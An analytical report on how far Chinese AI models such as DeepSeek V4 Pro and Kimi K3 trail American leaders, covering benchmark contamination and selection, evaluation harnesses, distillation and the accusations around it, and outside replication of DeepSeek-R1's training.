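Contamination alone doesn't explain why a follower looks closer to the leader than it is. If every developer's model has seen some of the answers, every score is too high, and the gap shrinks only if the follower's model has memorised more than the leader's. OpenAI found contamination in every model it tested, but it tested only American models, so its results don't show whether this is true of DeepSeek or Moonshot. On ARC-AGI-2, K3 shows no sign of having memorised the public puzzles. ARC Prize's task-by-task record shows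 that it solved only about half of the 120 public puzzles, no better than its 60.4% score on the hidden ones, though the two sets may not be equally hard.

Replacing a worn-out benchmark proved difficult. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In DeepSeek's comparison, all six models scored between 54.2% and 58.6% on it, with a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, scoring highest. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

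If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% means the leading model passed some broken ones. Part of this has an innocent explanation, because the auditors counted a task as broken if its tests were lax enough to pass an incomplete fix. But when the tests check for a detail the task doesn't state, a model needs luck or some knowledge of the original fix to pass.

DeepSeek and CAISI both evaluated V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified two months after OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels it "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

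### Practising for the test and choosing the tests

A developer can raise its scores without seeing a benchmark's questions. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can easily build practice tasks for reinforcement learning that closely imitate a public benchmark. Searching the training data for leaked questions won't detect this, because there are none. The model acquires a real skill, but it may be narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. A model that has practised on thousands of small repairs to well-known Python projects may still be poor at rewriting a whole tool in another language, as PortBench requires.

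Developers also choose which results to publish. At launch, Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents. None tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long texts, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics tests among them. Outsiders later found K3's largest deficits in hacking and hard mathematics. Moonshot may have left those subjects out because K3 was bad at them, or because it had concentrated on coding and office work. Either way, the list overstates how close K3 was to the frontier overall.

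### How the test is run

The same model can get very different scores depending on how long it is allowed to think. K3 solved 60.4% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at its highest effort setting and 12.4% at its lowest. V4 Pro scored 38.3% on Apex, a set of difficult mathematics problems, at maximum effort and 0.4% with reasoning turned off. thezvi notes that Moonshot ran all its K3 benchmarks at maximum effort and that K3 typically uses far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's table also gives those two models at their highest settings, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But someone who needs quick or cheap answers may see a larger gap between K3 and those models.

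Agent tests also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek used its own harness and allowed up to 500 steps per task and 512,000 tokens of text at a time. CAISI used a standard harness with a limit of 500,000 tokens per task, with tokens weighted by type. V4 Pro scored 80.6% in DeepSeek's test and 74% in CAISI's. Opus 4.6 scored about two points lower in CAISI's test than in DeepSeek's table, so the gap between the two models grew from 0.2 points to 5. CAISI's token limit may have been too tight for V4 Pro, or DeepSeek may have tuned its harness to suit its own model. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

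K3 seems to depend less on its harness. It scored 67.5% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE with Moonshot's harness and 67.3% with a neutral one. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, it did slightly better with Anthropic's harness than with Moonshot's own.

Safety filters distort some comparisons in the follower's favour. When the filters flag a request to Fable 5, a weaker model can answer in its place. This happened on 35% of the tasks when Moonshot tested Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, where K3 won by 42 to 35. On Agents' Last Exam, where K3 also beat Fable 5, the official ranking marks 40% of Fable's tasks as downgraded. These scores fairly reflect what a customer subject to the filters would get, but they are a poor guide to which developer has the more capable model.

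### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI is a US government body judging a Chinese model, so it deserves the same scrutiny as DeepSeek. In its defence, it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and published results showing that DeepSeek's V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests.

Fixing the list in advance prevents an evaluator from dropping tests that turn out badly, but the list can still favour one side. By April 2026, CAISI knew from its own work on Kimi K2 Thinking that Chinese models tended to be weak at hacking. Hacking is an obvious thing for a government security body to test, so including it is not evidence of bad faith, but the size of the gap depends on how much it counts. CAISI weights subjects equally, so one hacking test counts as much as three mathematics tests combined. Averaging the nine benchmarks in the table this way puts V4 Pro 20 points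 behind GPT-5.5. If each benchmark counts equally, the gap is 14 points.

NIST criticizes DeepSeek for reporting benchmarks selectively, but one of NIST's own charts is open to the same criticism. It sets the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report beside benchmarks from CAISI's list "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". The chart leaves out the mathematics tests, where V4 Pro was nearly level, so the full results table is a better guide.

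CAISI might also have run the model badly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, 90% against 90.1%. This is good evidence that the model itself was working properly, but weaker evidence that the agent tests were run well, because GPQA Diamond consists of single questions and needs no harness. The two organisations' scores did differ on SWE-bench Verified, the one agent benchmark they both ran.

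The hardest objection to answer is that PortBench is secret, so outsiders can't audit it. CAISI had not published a detailed description of the benchmark when it reported the results, although it promised one. OpenAI's audits found serious faults in two benchmarks that engineers worldwide had been using, and finding them required access to the tasks, the tests and the original fixes. If some of PortBench's tests reject working programs, nobody outside CAISI is likely to find out.

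The narrow choice of GPT-5.4 mini as the only reference model affects CAISI's cost comparison but not the eight-month lag.

Other organisations have found gaps in the same direction. The UK's AISI placed V4 Pro below a seven-month-old Claude model on its simulated network. Epoch AI's mathematics results for K3 and the WeirdML team's longer lags on private tests do not depend on CAISI. So it is fairly safe to conclude that these models were further behind than their best public scores suggested. The eight-month figure is much less certain, because it depends on CAISI's selection and weighting.

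### What a held-out test cannot show

Hiding the test questions stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still train on similar questions. The format of ARC-AGI-2 is public, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the benchmark's 400 public training tasks exist partly to demonstrate that format. A developer can write thousands of similar puzzles. A high score on the hidden set then shows that the model can solve new puzzles of this type, not just recall answers, but it doesn't show that the skill extends to anything else.

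Few held-out tests are completely secret. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the questions to its developer's computers. ARC Prize calls the set it uses for this "semi-private" and warns that exposing the tasks this way carries some risk. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips, so its test sent no puzzles to DeepSeek. If questions leak, companies with closed models are in a better position to benefit, and the leading American models are closed. There is no evidence that any of these companies has benefited from leaked questions.

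A held-out test also covers only its own subject. K3 came second on a private test of office work but well behind on hidden puzzles, so anyone judging from one result would have been wrong about the other. When a follower does badly on a held-out test, its public scores may be inflated, or it may be weak in that subject. To tell which, an evaluator needs public and hidden questions of the same kind and difficulty, which few benchmarks provide.

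A secret test can still be the wrong difficulty for comparing models. The data company Surge AI tests models on professional tax work and passes an attempt only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. In its *DAYJOB* results from late 2026, K3 scored 0%, but so did France's Mistral Large 4, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored only 10.8%. When most models score close to zero, the results show as little about the distance between them as when they all score 96%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash passed 1.2% of attempts, a ninth of the leader's rate, whereas it had been 3% behind on LiveBench.

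## How do followers catch up, and can they overtake?

The first developer to reach a capability has to find out whether it is possible and which of many approaches works, and has to pay for the ones that fail. A follower already knows the capability is possible, usually has some idea how the leader achieved it, and can often buy access to a model that has it.

Those advantages could save followers a lot of compute. OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. A follower that knew the results of all the other work could in principle have trained the same models with that tenth alone. Many followers need a saving about that large. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

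Epoch AI describes three ways to make up for having less compute. A follower can invent better methods faster than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Each closes the gap only to the extent that it helps the follower more than the leader. If the leader has ten times as much compute and both sides adopt a method that halves the compute they need, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute.

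### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to look for efficient methods. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) links the popularity of mixture of experts among Chinese developers to American export controls on advanced chips. Epoch AI adds that small developers can afford bolder experiments. If a new design fails in a $5 million run, the developer loses $5 million, while a leader that tried it in a run a hundred times larger would lose $500 million. Leaders may therefore stick to methods they trust, although they could try a risky design in a small run first.

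Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how much this route can yield. Moonshot AI says that changes to the architecture made K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Huang Zhenxin, who heads the company's enterprise business, also says that a new optimiser achieves with 20 trillion tokens of text what would otherwise take 40 trillion. If both figures are right and the gains multiply, K3's methods are five times as efficient as K2's, which is half the improvement needed to close a tenfold gap. But developers tend to overestimate their own inventions. The leaders also improved their methods during that year, so K3's gain relative to them was smaller than its gain over K2.

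Leaders have research advantages of their own. They can run more experiments, and some of the most valuable methods show their full benefit only in large runs. They also pay better. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is still about two to one after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

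Leading developers probably have the advantage in inventing new methods. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. They may not have needed their extra compute to do so, since many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took little compute to develop. But if small developers could usually out-invent large ones, we would expect them to have produced more of the biggest advances. DeepSeek's MLA and GRPO are among the best examples so far of inventions by smaller developers, and neither brings close to a tenfold gain.

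### Copying the leader's methods

Sometimes the most useful thing followers learn from a leader is that a method works. OpenAI kept how it trained o1 secret, but competitors learned from its announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth their effort. DeepSeek released R1 four months after the o1 preview, and xAI and Anthropic released reasoning models about a month after that.

Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's method within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, Anthropic spent most of the five months before its own release on something other than finding the method. The full delay was probably longer than five months, because OpenAI had presumably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it.

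The protein-prediction program RoseTTAFold shows how far a follower can get with general hints. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in late 2020. Within about seven months, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a similar program. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture, loss functions or training innovations. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 (1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹). But it scored only about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. DeepMind published the missing details on the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

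Methods also spread through papers and through people who change jobs, which helps leaders at least as much as followers. DeepSeek published far more about R1 than OpenAI did about o1, and OpenAI's researchers could read it. Scientific American quotes Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, as saying that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but others have moved to the large companies, especially from universities.

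At best, copying gives a follower the same methods as the leader, who still has ten times the compute. Epoch AI notes that even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader moved further ahead.

Copying could also save a follower compute on experiments, and the tenfold saving would have to come from there. But MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their research compute on things other than final runs, so copying had not let them skip most experiments. Research on other industries also suggests modest effects. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2% to 3%, though market value is a poor stand-in for compute savings.

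### Learning from the leader's outputs

Distillation helps followers more clearly than the other two routes, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. In its original form, a student model learns from the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" a 70% chance of coming next, "so" 20% and "thus" 10%. Training adjusts the student to minimise

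loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

summed over all possible tokens, and this pushes the student towards the same percentages.

Customers of a closed model normally see only the text it writes, so an outside developer trains a student model on that text instead of on the teacher's token probabilities. Each token then provides less information, because the text shows that the teacher wrote "therefore" but not how likely it was to write "so". Over many examples, the student still learns the teacher's tendencies. People now call this looser method "distillation" too.

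Distillation can also teach a weak model to solve problems that it rarely solves on its own. Reinforcement learning fails on these problems because the model produces too few successful attempts to learn from, but a teacher's solution gives it each step of a successful attempt.

DeepSeek tested this by fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples made with R1. Epoch AI estimates that these examples total around 4 billion tokens, about 1/3,700 of V3's pretraining text. The table shows the models' scores on AIME, MATH (a set of competition problems), and GPQA Diamond.

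| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model's MATH score was 86% of R1's, but on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, it scored only 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing. A small student model can learn to solve familiar kinds of math problems, but it can store little of the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires. The 32-billion-parameter model uses almost as many parameters per token as R1 but has only 1/21 as many in total, which may be why it also fell further behind R1 on GPQA than on MATH.

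The apparent compute saving depends just as much on the test. Epoch AI estimates that the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models to reach the same GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less to reach the same MATH score. A developer that wanted only good math scores could therefore easily close a tenfold compute gap, which is a good reason to distrust claims of parity that rest on a few benchmarks.

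Evidence about distillation's effect on broad abilities is more limited. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers also made improvements other than distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in training text as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do considerably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual recall.

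From this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also doesn't replace pretraining. The Qwen models needed training on trillions of tokens before they could benefit much from 4 billion tokens from R1.

Leaders can limit the saving by restricting their best models to internal use or chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says a follower usually still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model work well across many kinds of task. That means building environments in which the model can practise and paying for its many failed attempts. A stronger model can also help by writing practice tasks or grading answers, but the follower still has to run the training.

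### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaching its terms of service by collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale to train their own models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic described the technique, known as distillation, as legitimate and said developers routinely use it on their own models. None of the three accused companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

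At Lambert's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. Lambert thinks an amount like MiniMax's could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's would be less than half of what it used to distil R1 into Qwen. Even if every detail is correct, the accusation is much stronger evidence about MiniMax than about DeepSeek. However, some of DeepSeek's requests allegedly had Claude grade answers, and a small number of those might be valuable.

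Anthropic argued that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models, and that this strengthens the case for export controls. The number of exchanges can't establish such dependence. That would take a comparison of the same model trained with and without Claude's outputs, which Anthropic didn't publish. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has long supported the controls. But OpenAI has complained too, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. Later in 2026, Anthropic made similar accusations against seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Xiaomi, according to the American radio station WDEZ.

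DeepSeek had already responded to a suspicion that it trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs when *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although the base model would have picked up some AI-written text from the web. Scientific American quotes Sun as saying this was as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, couldn't be completely sure but thought DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without such examples. DeepSeek's reply was about R1's reasoning and OpenAI's models, so it is compatible with Anthropic's accusation.

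Within days of Kimi K3's release, people were speculating that Moonshot had distilled it from another model. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that the company must have trained a new frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases.

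The employee counted from 1 July, but Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Five weeks is very little time to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, so K3 can't simply be a copy of Fable. It is enough time to add a few billion tokens of Fable's answers at the end of training. The day before Kratsios's accusation, Moonshot denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its new architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's release on other grounds, conceded that distillation couldn't account for its performance, which carries some weight because OpenAI is a competitor.

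The Decoder suggests that K3's poor hacking scores may be a sign of distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would have had few examples to learn from. This is plausible, but K3 was also well behind in very hard mathematics, which the filters don't target. Moonshot may have concentrated on other subjects. Comparisons of writing style also provide indirect evidence. One suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give it.

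Three American security agencies made the broadest accusation in September. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. But the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and R1 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out more than six months after R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but they don't distinguish between versions. The list for Moonshot even includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

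The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1, 4 billion tokens would cost $240,000, which would not have changed the figure much. The figure also leaves out a larger cost, that of developing the teacher model, which the follower does not pay.

China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it described distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Those points concern fairness and don't rule out that Chinese companies trained on the outputs of American models. Several American companies have made similar complaints, so some Chinese companies probably did this on a large scale. Nobody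 has published a measurement of how much it improved their models.

### Can a follower overtake?

Suppose that methods spread instantly and a follower's compute stays at a tenth of what the leader uses today. The follower will reach the leader's current level once better methods have made up the difference. The time this takes is

lag in months = 12 × log(G / d) / log(r)

where G is the compute gap, d is the saving from distillation and r is the yearly efficiency gain from better methods. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate of r, which excludes distilled models, is 6. With a tenfold gap, the lag is then 15 months without distillation, 8 months if distillation saves a factor of 3, and just under 5 months if it saves a factor of 5.

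Most estimates of the actual lag in 2026 were between four and nine months. The agreement may be partly luck, since followers' budgets grow and methods take time to spread. But by this formula, the lag falls to zero only if distillation makes up for the entire compute gap. Even then the follower has only caught up, and it needs more compute or better methods of its own to get ahead.

Followers with enough compute can come late to an important method and still overtake the leaders before long. Anthropic had no reasoning model when DeepSeek released R1, but in November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first.

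The argument that a Chinese developer could do the same rests partly on the number of Chinese developers. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models. On one popular ranking in December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese developers placed above the best American open model. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that such a large field has no single point of failure and is more likely to produce surprises. A good idea can also spread quickly among companies that publish their methods. But these companies share a limited supply of chips, which makes it harder for any of them to train a model at the leaders' scale.

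Chinese developers' supply of chips could grow. Gul reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June 2026, LongCat 2.0 was among the top three models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This is good evidence that a popular model can be trained on Chinese chips, but not that a frontier model can. Chinese developers may also rent chips abroad or obtain smuggled ones. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Kratsios alleged Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips for K3, and that Nvidia's chief disputed this.

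For now, compute is scarce. Within 48 hours of K3's release, demand came close to the limit of what Moonshot AI's computers could handle, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the capability gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, given export controls and the enormous data centres under construction in the United States. It was much less certain about the longer term. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, had recently said that the gap may be "actually widening", even though his company benefits from looking close to the frontier. In the formula above, with distillation saving a factor of 3, increasing the compute gap from 10-fold to 30-fold would lengthen the lag from 8 months to 15.

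Leaders could also extend their lead by using their own models for research. Followers can use the leaders' public models too, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code to write its own internal software. But followers can't use a leader's unreleased models, and they can't run as many copies. In April Epoch AI judged the benefit of using models for research noticeable but not yet transformative, and expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stays the same.

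Overtaking is much easier in a single field, because a small developer can concentrate its compute on one subject and distillation saves the most on narrow skills. Gul expects different Chinese companies to take the lead in different areas, rather than one company beating the Americans at everything, and gives ByteDance's video generator Seedance as an example. Similarly, K3 took first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking.

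A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need an invention at least as important as reasoning models to lead across a broad range of abilities, and would have to keep it secret long enough to benefit. That would be difficult for companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish papers and release their weights, because a leader could adopt the same method and apply ten times as much compute to it.

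## What does independent replication establish?

DeepSeek described how it trained R1 and released the weights, so R1 is a good case for asking how much outsiders can confirm about a leading model. They might try to replicate four different things:

| What they replicate | What they need | Position for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its scores | The weights, the test questions and the test settings | Anyone with enough chips can rerun them |
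| Its training method | The training questions, the settings and a similar base model | Several groups got the method to work on smaller models |
| Its cost | The method, the same kind of chips and equally good software | Outsiders have only checked the arithmetic |
| The claim that one technique caused a gain | Runs with and without the technique, with everything else equal | A few tests, mostly in mathematics |

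Outside researchers can use open weights to check only a model's scores, because the weights contain no readable record of the training text, the settings, the chip hours or the failed attempts.

### Rerunning the scores

CAISI ran V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond itself and got almost exactly the score DeepSeek had reported. This replication is good evidence that DeepSeek reported its result honestly, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answers would score just as well in both runs.

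To limit memorisation, DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or solution, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek admits that the method misses paraphrases, so R1 may have seen versions of questions from benchmarks released before 2024.

An exam that didn't exist during training is a better check for memorisation. On AIME 2025, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of 15 problems and o1 solved 12. R1's 75% is only slightly below its 79.8% on the 2024 exam, so memorised answers probably explain little of the 2024 score. DeepSeek ran this test itself, but anyone can repeat it with the weights.

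The comparison with o1 is harder to repeat. DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China and took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, so most of the comparison relied on each company's tests of its own model. Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, tested both models the same way. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Gemini model in its ranking that corrects for writing style.

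### What Nature's reviewers could check

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025. Scientific American reports that R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down its descriptions of the model in human terms and added technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and more about safety. The published version still uses the human term "aha moment" for the point in training when R1-Zero suddenly began to write "wait" much more often.

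Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper, said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. But he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about the models' inner workings. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and proper formatting, so every step of a successful attempt got credit, even the dead ends. R1-Zero's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how it reaches an answer. Kambhampati also said a fixed set of problems can't show whether a model is reasoning or remembering.

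The training data is the largest gap. In April 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an outside study of R1's reasoning, said R1-Zero's training questions came from "unknown sources". The *Nature* version included samples of the data and statistics about the rest, but not the full set. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek got 4 points on the first 15 questions, which all concern data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, whose author had published a critique of the *Nature* paper, also objects to the opaque data and the difficulty of reproducing the work.

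Peer reviewers checked whether DeepSeek's account was clear and believable, but they didn't repeat the training. The reviewer Lewis Tunstall cited other labs' attempts to replicate the method as evidence that it works. In a *Nature* news story reprinted by Scientific American, he called the evidence "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance.

### Repeating the training

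*DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, can be compared fairly directly with DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek had applied R1-Zero's method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47% on AIME 2024. The DAPO team started from the same base model, used standard GRPO and reached only 30%. Other groups had had similar trouble, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's January paper had left out critical details.

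The team then made five changes, which raised the score to 50%. One that helped was raising the upper limit on how far a single update can change a token's probability, from the usual 20% to 28%. With the 20% limit, a token with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2%, while a token with a 90% chance can rise almost to certainty, and the model soon stopped trying unusual approaches.

The *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper reports that the company used a setting of 10, which allows an elevenfold rise, in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek warns that lower values can hurt performance. The team had therefore been led by its failed first run to a setting that DeepSeek also considered crucial.

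The largest gain, 8 points, came from dropping questions that the model answered correctly on every attempt or on none, since these provide no signal under GRPO. The team added the changes one after another and measured this one last, so a different order might have given it a larger or smaller share of the total gain.

*DAPO* also reports beating DeepSeek's result with half the training steps, but this is weak evidence of greater efficiency:

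- AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a lead of 3 points is less than one problem.
- The team trained only on mathematics, while DeepSeek also used code and science questions.
- The two groups used different settings when they tested their models.
- The team generated extra answers and threw many away, so half the steps doesn't mean half the compute.

The experiment shows that DeepSeek's general method works about as well for another group once that group has found the right settings.

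In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for 27 hours on eight A100 chips. That is 216 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 hours on a faster chip for R1-Zero. Their model scored 43.3%, far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and Alibaba had already done the mathematical pretraining.

| Who trained it | Base model | Reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 |
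|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1-Zero) | V3, 671B | 101,000 H800 hours | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-32B | Over 10,000 steps | 47% |
| *DAPO*, standard GRPO | Qwen2.5-32B | Math questions only | 30% |
| *DAPO*, all changes | Qwen2.5-32B | Half of DeepSeek's steps | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 216 A100 hours | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek | Qwen2-Math-7B | About 10,000 steps | 22.3% |

Whether the method works depends heavily on the base model. DeepSeek says its early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts failed because the models' answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. A failed reproduction on a small model is therefore weak evidence against the method.

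Success with a Qwen model can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0% when the question was wrapped in R1-Zero's standard instructions. A project that started with those instructions could report a very large gain, even if the model already had much of that ability. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined to their answers, which would have been similar to supervised fine-tuning.

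None of these projects repeated the run on V3 itself. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, repeating it would cost about $202,000 in chip time, which many companies could afford. The missing training questions are probably a bigger obstacle. Until someone repeats the run, the evidence for R1-Zero's cost consists of DeepSeek's figures and outsiders' checks that they are plausible.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

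Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once. Training that raises its success rate to 80% makes it far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does anything more than make models solve such problems more often.

Kambhampati's explanation is that if the correct answer is already among the model's 15 or so most likely guesses, training can make it the most likely one. Liu and colleagues found supporting evidence when they gave V3's base model 500 competition problems. It already wrote things like "Aha!" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that such reflective words became five to seven times as common while it trained R1-Zero. Together, these results suggest that training strengthened an existing habit.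 Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained self-reflection.

DeepSeek presents the growth of this behaviour as "self-evolution", but its own training settings may have contributed. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. DeepSeek reports that this change made both answer length and scores jump.

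GRPO may also lengthen answers by accident. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual version divides the training signal for each answer by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of one with 1,000 tokens, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. When they removed this division and one other adjustment, wrong answers stopped growing and accuracy did not drop. The formula in DeepSeek's R1 paper doesn't include the division, so it is unclear whether R1-Zero's training had this bias.

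*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used GPT-4o to look for four behaviours in models' answers, including checking intermediate results and going back to fix a mistake. This is a better way to study these habits than counting words, because a model can write "wait" without checking or fixing anything.

DeepSeek's best counter-evidence is its run on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI previewed o1. That base model could hardly have learned its reasoning from the outputs of o1 or its successors. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while Alibaba's fine-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. The 2025 result also rules out memorised questions. But the run doesn't show that the base model couldn't have solved those problems with enough attempts.

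To test whether training added new abilities, researchers can give the base model many attempts at each problem and check whether the trained model solves any that the base model never does. With enough attempts, however, the base model can appear to solve problems by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 6% chance of finding the right answer at least once in 64 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000.

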